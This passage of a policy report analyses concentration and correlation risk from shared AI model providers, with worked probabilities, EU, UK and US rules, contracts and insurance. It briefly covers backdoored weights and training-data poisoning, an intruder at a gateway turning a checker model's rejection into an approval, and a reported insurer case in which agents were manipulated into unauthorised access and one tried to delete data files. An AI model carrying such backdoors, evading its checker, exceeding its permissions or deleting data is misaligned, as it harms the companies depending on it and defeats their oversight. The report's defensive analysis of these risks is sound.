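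3 × 80³ / 8,760² ≈ 0.02,

or once in 50 years. But outages may be more common when traffic is heavy or engineers are making changes. If they all fell within the busiest quarter of the hours, the figure would be 0.32, or about once in three years.

Providers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, if users who leave one during an outage overload the others.

### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

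In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen released a joint report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The report distinguishes concentration risk from correlation risk, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Concentration risk comes from relying on the same supplier, which may be hidden behind several products. Correlation risk comes from systems that respond in similar ways, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Such systems can all make the same bad decision while appearing to work normally.

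Switching providers can reduce concentration risk but leave correlation risk unchanged, so insurers could still receive claims at the same time, even from customers in different industries.

The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It describes how losses could spread, but does not estimate how often this happens or what it would cost. It recommends mapping the models, data sources and infrastructure behind each business process. Many companies have not done this. IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) describes a survey in which 91% of respondents said they did not fully understand their AI dependencies, though IBM sells technology to companies with that problem.

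### Three uses of diversity

Diversity can mean keeping a backup provider, having a second model check the first, or limiting how much of an industry relies on one supplier. Each helps with different upstream failures.

| Upstream failure | Backup provider | Second model as a checker | Limit on an industry's reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost access | Keeps the product running, unless both providers fail | No help, and one more service that has to work | Fewer companies stop at once |
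| Break-in at the serving layer | Lets the company leave the affected host, but sends its data to more places | Can catch an altered tool call, but not copying of prompts | One break-in exposes fewer companies |
| Backdoored weights | Provides a replacement once somebody finds the backdoor | Can catch a visibly harmful action | One trigger works at fewer companies |
| Subtle misalignment | Provides a replacement once somebody notices | Can catch errors that the two models don't share | Fewer companies share the same tendency |

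A backup provider is most useful when access fails. During the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, other developers' models remained available. Confidentiality is a different matter, because a single break-in is enough to expose data. If a company sends the same data to two hosts that each have a 1% chance of a break-in, and r is again 0.3, the chance that at least one leaks it is

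2p − P(both fail) ≈ 1.7%.

Using a second host as a backup makes an outage less likely to stop the product, but it also makes a data leak more likely. The company can avoid most of this added risk by sending real customer data to the backup only in an emergency and testing the connection with invented data.

A company can have a second model answer the same question separately and have staff review any disagreement. Suppose each model is wrong 1% of the time, the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.3, and they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Then both models give the same wrong answer to about 0.18% of requests. The check catches about 82% of the main model's errors, and staff have to review about 1.5% of requests. This assumes that each question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of a contract will differ in wording, so the company would need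 to compare specific facts, such as dates and amounts.

Asking the second model to grade the main model's answer is often more convenient, but the grades can be wrong. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for judging other models. Models weaker than the judge scored too high because the judge accepted mistakes it would have made itself, especially when both came from the same developer. Stronger models scored too low. A cheap checker may therefore reject good work from an expensive model, and a checker from the same family as the main model may miss some of the errors it is meant to catch.

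To guard against backdoors, a model that checks another should come from a different base model, but both could still have the same backdoor. An outsider who publishes poisoned documents on the web could get it into several developers' training data.

Limiting an industry's reliance on one provider protects the system more than it protects any one company. If 1,000 companies use one provider with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. If half of them move to a second provider with the same risk, and the correlation between the two providers' failures (r) is 0.3, the chance that all 1,000 fail falls to 0.31%. But the chance that at least 500 fail rises from 1% to 1.7%. Each company's own risk stays at 1%, so somebody would probably have to require the move.

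Spreading companies over more providers also makes a failure easier for the remaining providers to absorb. If five providers have equal shares and one goes down, the other four need to handle 1.25 times their normal traffic, compared with the 2.2 times estimated for a failure of Anthropic's whole service.

A European Central Bank paper of November 2026 found that relying on the same technology could expose financial institutions to common risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. If one bank uses a model for credit scoring and another bank uses the same model to detect fraud, a fault in the model could affect both. Caps on the use of a supplier would have to count the underlying model as well as the product, because an industry could otherwise buy from ten vendors whose products all run on the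 same model.

### The case for relying on one large provider

A single provider can be the safer choice if it is reliable enough. If two providers each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both are down at once 0.31% of the time. A single provider would match that if it failed about a third as often as each of the two. If their failures were independent, it would have to fail a hundredth as often. The case for choosing the best provider and staying with it therefore gets stronger as providers' failures become more correlated.

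Large providers can spread the cost of security over many customers. A team that watches for intruders day and night costs about the same whether it protects ten customers or 10,000. But large providers don't necessarily have fewer break-ins, because they are also more attractive targets. An attacker can justify far more effort to break into a host that gives access to thousands of companies than one that gives access to a dozen.

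Central repair is a clearer advantage. When Anthropic fixed its faults in 2025, most customers didn't have to do anything. If 50 hosts run their own copies of a faulty model, each has to learn of the problem, then install and test the fix, and the slowest may take months. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues also point out that improving a shared component benefits everyone who builds on it.

A company with fewer suppliers also has fewer to vet and can examine each more closely. If it has 20 days a year to examine its AI suppliers, it can spend 10 days on each of two suppliers or two days on each of ten. In two days it can probably read a supplier's security documents, but not check whether prompts go where the supplier says they do. Each additional supplier also needs its own contract, access keys and tests.

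These advantages are strongest for a small company whose product can be offline for an afternoon without much harm. A hospital or payment company has more reason to pay for a second provider, because even a very reliable provider will sometimes fail.

### When the gateway is the shared weak point

Companies that use several models often reach them through one gateway, so every request depends on it. Suppose two models are each down 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their outages. Both would be down at once about 0.31% of the time. If the gateway is also down 0.1% of the time, independently of the models, the product is unavailable about 0.41% of the time. If the two models failed independently, they would both be down only 0.01% of the time. The gateway would then cause about nine-tenths of the outages, and adding a third model would hardly help.

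A break-in at the gateway, for instance through a poisoned update like LiteLLM's, can be worse than an outage because it exposes the keys and prompts for all the providers. If the company also routes its checking model through the gateway, an intruder could alter the main model's tool call and then change the checker's rejection to an approval.

A company can reduce this risk by keeping a direct connection to one provider, with a separate key that the gateway never handles. The checker can use that connection every day, which also shows that it still works. In an outage, the company can send its most urgent requests over the same connection. These requests will bypass the gateway's filters and logs, so the company has to decide beforehand which ones it can safely send that way.

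## What laws, supervisors, contracts and insurers require

Banks in the European Union must plan for the loss of an important technology supplier, and supervisors can inspect the largest suppliers directly. Most other businesses that build on AI models have only the protections in their contracts. No EU, British or US federal law requires companies in general to use more than one model developer.

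### Financial supervision in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It covers technology suppliers in general, so a bank that runs a chatbot on a hosted model has to manage the model's provider much as it manages its cloud host.

DORA requires financial firms to build networks that they can disconnect or divide immediately, which would help contain a misbehaving agent. They must also be able to detect unusual activity. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. They also need a plan for leaving the supplier. The contract must require the supplier to tell them about developments that could seriously affect the service. DORA permits firms to use several suppliers but does not require it.

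European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The criteria include the supplier's importance to the financial system and whether customers have suitable alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

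No dedicated model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list in early December 2026. Google and Microsoft, which also develop models, are on it as suppliers of technology services in general. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody has set a date.

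How supervisors compile the list may delay this. They began with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). About half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, and a bank that buys Claude through Amazon has its contract with Amazon. Unless banks also record the developer behind the service, the registers will understate how many banks depend on that developer.

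Supervisors can examine how a designated supplier reports incidents, uses subcontractors and secures its systems, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) explains. They can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. They can also fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 million a day, or $250 million over six months.

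The fines don't apply to a supplier that merely rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using such a supplier, but they might hesitate to do so if many banks can't replace it.

Most of the suppliers' parent companies are also outside the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The same problem would arise with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose European offices don't train the models.

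Suppliers caused one third of the sector's technology failures, according to the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure covers all kinds of technology and doesn't show how many of the failures involved AI.

### The UK regime and the Financial Stability Board

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee them. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical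 third parties* reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

British regulators can make and enforce binding rules for these suppliers, not just issue recommendations. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists self-assessments, reviews by outside experts and tests of how suppliers would cope with disruptive scenarios. Suppliers must also report incidents in stages to regulators and the affected financial firms. A similar duty on a model provider would give banks some of the details they need to find faulty outputs in their own records.

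However, the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and only how well those services withstand disruption. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says that designating a supplier is not the same as authorising it. This kind of oversight would be poorly suited to a model that stays online but gives slightly worse answers.

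Earlier in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate major AI and cloud providers under the regime before the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. After the November round, none of the nine companies on the list was a dedicated model developer.

A survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to British financial firms, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

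The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally, but its recommendations are not binding. In October 2025 it found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked data (FSB, 2025). It considered dependence on outside suppliers one of the risks that were particularly hard to track.

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out 12 practices for financial firms. It recommends that firms record which AI providers they depend on, including those further up the supply chain. For important and risky uses, firms should have an exit plan, such as switching to another provider or doing the work by hand. They can also ask providers how they would cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

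The draft also covers suppliers that disclose too little. A bank could test such a supplier's model more thoroughly before using it, use it only for unimportant tasks at first, or require stricter approval for some actions. If these steps don't reduce the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the model. Some large banks' contracts already require providers to notify them of changes, and these banks also read providers' release notes to catch new AI features they haven't approved.

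The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, with more on agents and outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of its cases, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

### What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

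The EU's AI Act applies directly to model developers in every industry. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the foundation models discussed here, have applied since August 2025. Under the Act, the European Commission could fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that a later law, the Digital Omnibus, changed some of the Act's deadlines.

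Article 53 requires the provider to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must describe what the model can and can't do, its intended uses, its technical requirements, and the kind and origin of its training data. The provider must keep it up to date, but the article sets no notice period for changing or retiring a model. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model is among the most powerful.

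The Act sets stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models and the computers that hold them, and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for those reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

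These reports go to the authorities, so a deployer may learn nothing from them. An incident also counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, a breach of fundamental rights or major damage to property. A chatbot that makes too many refund promises would not come close to meeting that definition, even if a thousand companies had the same problem.

A fine-tuner can become a provider under the Act and take on a provider's duties. In guidelines of July 2025 the Commission said this should generally happen when

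computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model.

Composer 2 would pass this test easily, since Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base did, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it would probably have to document its changes as a provider, but not Moonshot's earlier training.

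Very few other fine-tuners come close. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes all of it on 2,000 support chats of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. With the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the company uses

(2,000 × 1,000 × 3) / 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.00004%

of the original amount. Yet in experiments a few thousand training examples were enough to introduce a backdoor or broad misalignment. The threshold measures how much training a company did, which is a poor guide to how much harm the training could do.

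### Warnings after a break-in

Two other EU laws require companies to warn their customers about some security failures. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a hosting firm or router that processes personal data for a deployer to tell the deployer about a breach of that data without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The three hosting firms in the Dragos study did not know about their intruders, so this duty would have started only when Dragos contacted them. The duty also doesn't cover stolen source code or passwords for machines unless personal data leaked too.

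The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began in September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

These rules work well for a poisoned gateway or client library if a company supplies it commercially. Volunteers who publish open-source code without charging for it are largely exempt. The law also generally excludes services that customers only reach over the internet, unless the service supports a product they install. How the law would treat a backdoor in a downloaded weights file is less clear, since there may be no flawed code to identify and patch.

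### US rules, proposals and the Paris Call

In response to the SolarWinds compromise, Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 directed US federal agencies to buy software from suppliers that develop it securely. The White House budget office later required those suppliers to sign a standard form confirming that they followed certain practices, such as protecting the systems where they build their software. In January 2026, the office withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what assurance to demand.

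These rules never covered a model provider's sales to private companies. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a version of the secure development practices for generative AI, which adds measures such as protecting weights and checking training data for signs of poisoning. Following it is voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but not to their customers.

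Members of Congress have proposed going further, but none of their three main bills had become law by 4 December 2026. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Evaluators who could see training records might find a fault that no deployer could detect from outside.

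The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If an agent deleted another company's files, that company might be able to sue the model's developer, even if the deployer had agreed to a liability limit in its own contract.

A government power to block dangerous models could interrupt the products built on them. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers lost both models the same evening. Requiring approval before release would cause less disruption because nobody would depend on the model yet. For models already in use, a law could require the government to allow a transition period unless the danger was immediate.

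The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines. Shared alerts could help one developer recognise a fault that another had found, but deployers would benefit only if the developers passed the information on.

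### What provider contracts promise

Outside finance, a deployer's main protection is its contract with the provider. Providers' standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer, but large customers can negotiate better terms.

An uptime promise is the most concrete protection, though many cheaper plans don't include one. Under a typical cloud contract, the provider promises 99.9% availability each month and refunds part of the bill if it falls short. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Anthropic gave a figure of 99.05% for its API in early 2026, which would mean almost seven hours of downtime over 30 days.

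Suppose a deployer pays $20,000 a month and the contract refunds 10% of a month's fee when the provider misses its uptime promise. The deployer gets back $2,000, usually as credit towards later bills. If the outage cost it $50,000 in sales, it bears the other $48,000. Uptime promises also usually count only failed requests, so Anthropic's 2025 faults, which made answers worse while the service kept running, would hardly have changed measured uptime.

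Providers usually give deployers about two months' notice before retiring a model, but standard terms generally let them suspend a service much faster for legal or security reasons. A deployer with enough bargaining power could also ask for notice of changes to the software around a fixed model version.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 standard commercial terms both limited most claims to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits. Under that limit, a customer that pays $20,000 a month could recover at most $240,000. If a backdoored agent leaked the customer's passwords and caused $5 million in damage, $240,000 would cover less than 5% of the loss.

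Providers have a good reason for these limits. If 1,000 such customers suffered the same loss, the total would be $5 billion, and the limits would reduce the provider's share to $240 million. Paying the full amount might bankrupt the provider, and every customer would then lose access. But the limits also give the provider less financial reason to prevent such losses, apart from the harm to its reputation.

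The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice and to take their data with them. For a business that fine-tunes a model, that data should include the training examples it uploaded, but perhaps not the tuned weights, because they contain the provider's own model.

### Why insurers struggle to price shared failures

Insurance could pay for losses that the contract leaves with the deployer, but a failure at a shared provider affects many policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of claims.

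An insurer has to charge for the expected claims and also for the capital it keeps in case of a bad year. If n customers buy a policy, a simple price for each is

[expected claims + k × (claims in a bad year − expected claims)] / n,

where k is the yearly cost of keeping one dollar of capital available. EU insurers must hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Say 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, and k is 10%.

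| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $19 million | $1,000 million |
| Price per customer | $10,900 | $109,000 |

The customer's own risk is the same in both columns, but the policy costs ten times as much when the failures share one cause. Hardly anyone would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

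If only a tenth of each customer's risk comes from the provider, all 1,000 customers fail together less often, once in 1,000 years on average. An insurer could then meet the one-in-200-year standard with enough money for only 18 claims. The policies would look cheap and well funded, but a shared failure would bankrupt the insurer.

Insurers also have little data for estimating these probabilities. They can draw on earlier technology failures, such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. But the CrowdStrike fault crashed computers within minutes, whereas a hidden fault in a model might take months to notice, and insurers would have to work out which of a customer's losses it had caused.

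Cyber policies often pay for an outage at a supplier only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. A deployer that had 20 separate one-hour outages in a quarter could therefore receive nothing. Insurers can also set a lower payout limit for losses that begin at a supplier. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

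The type of failure affects which policy might pay. A cyber policy usually covers stolen data, so it would probably apply to a break-in at a gateway. Bad advice from a misaligned model looks more like a professional mistake, which a professional liability policy covers. A backdoor could lead to a dispute over coverage, since the attacker may have changed the model long before it reached the policyholder, without ever entering the policyholder's network.

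Insurers could still push deployers to take precautions. Cyber insurers already ask applicants whether they use two-factor login and keep backups. They could charge companies less if they restrict their agents' permissions and regularly test a second provider. To control their own exposure, insurers also need to know which models each policyholder depends on, including models inside other vendors' products. They could then stop selling cover to users of one model before insuring too many of them.

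### How the requirements match the four failures

Existing rules deal much better with outages and break-ins than with faults in the model itself.

| Regime | Lost access | Break-in at the serving layer | Backdoored weights | Subtle misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for financial firms in the EU | Exit plans for important functions | Security controls, monitoring and incident reports | General testing and monitoring | General testing and monitoring |
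| UK critical third parties | Tests of disruptive scenarios | Incident reports to regulators and affected firms | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act | No duty to keep a model available | Security and incident reports for the largest models | Testing of the largest models | Testing of the largest models; reports only after serious harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No duty to keep a service available | Makers of commercial software must warn users | Unclear | Generally not covered |
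| Standard provider contract | Notice of retirement, sometimes refunds | Compensation up to a limit | Compensation up to a limit, if the customer can prove a breach | Usually no promise of correct answers |
| Insurance | Outages longer than the waiting period | Often covered | Open to dispute | Possibly covered, unless the policy excludes AI |

The gaps in the last two columns exist partly for technical reasons. No existing test can show that a large model has no backdoors, even if a law requires the provider to test for them. Legislators could more easily require the provider to keep records of its training data and earlier model versions, and to tell deployers quickly once it finds a fault, because neither duty depends on a reliable test.

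### Whether the law should require diversity

The main argument for making diversity compulsory is that it protects the whole economy more than the individual deployer, who therefore has little reason to pay for it. Banking law already has a comparable rule. EU banks generally may not lend a single client or group more than 25% of their core capital, so that one borrower's failure can't cause the bank to fail.

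Financial supervisors also worry that firms relying on similar models could respond to events in the same way. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), which reports on a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank. A rule that spread banks across several developers might reduce this risk, but models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

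On Menlo's estimates of API spending, a 30% cap on each provider's market share would force customers to move 26% of all spending to other providers, because Anthropic is 25 percentage points over that limit and OpenAI is one point over. The three largest providers could together have at most 90%, so the smaller providers' combined share would have to at least double from its present 5%. Some customers would end up with a worse model, or with a host that has less money for security.

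Such a cap might also fail to reduce the number of companies at risk. A few heavy users account for most spending, so they could move enough of it elsewhere to satisfy the cap while thousands of small firms stayed with the provider. A cap on the number of dependent companies would avoid this, but the regulator would then have to decide which companies must leave.

Requiring each company to have a second provider is simpler and close to what DORA's exit plans already involve, but it would not spread the risk by itself. If every bank chose the same main provider and the same backup, an outage at the first would send them all to the second at once. A supervisor could spot this problem in advance by collecting the banks' plans and adding up the capacity they expect from each provider.

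For a small company, a second provider may cost more than the occasional outage. A rule limited to services that people can't easily do without, such as payments and emergency care, would avoid most of that expense. It could require a working substitute and let the company choose between another model, simpler software or staff who do the work by hand.
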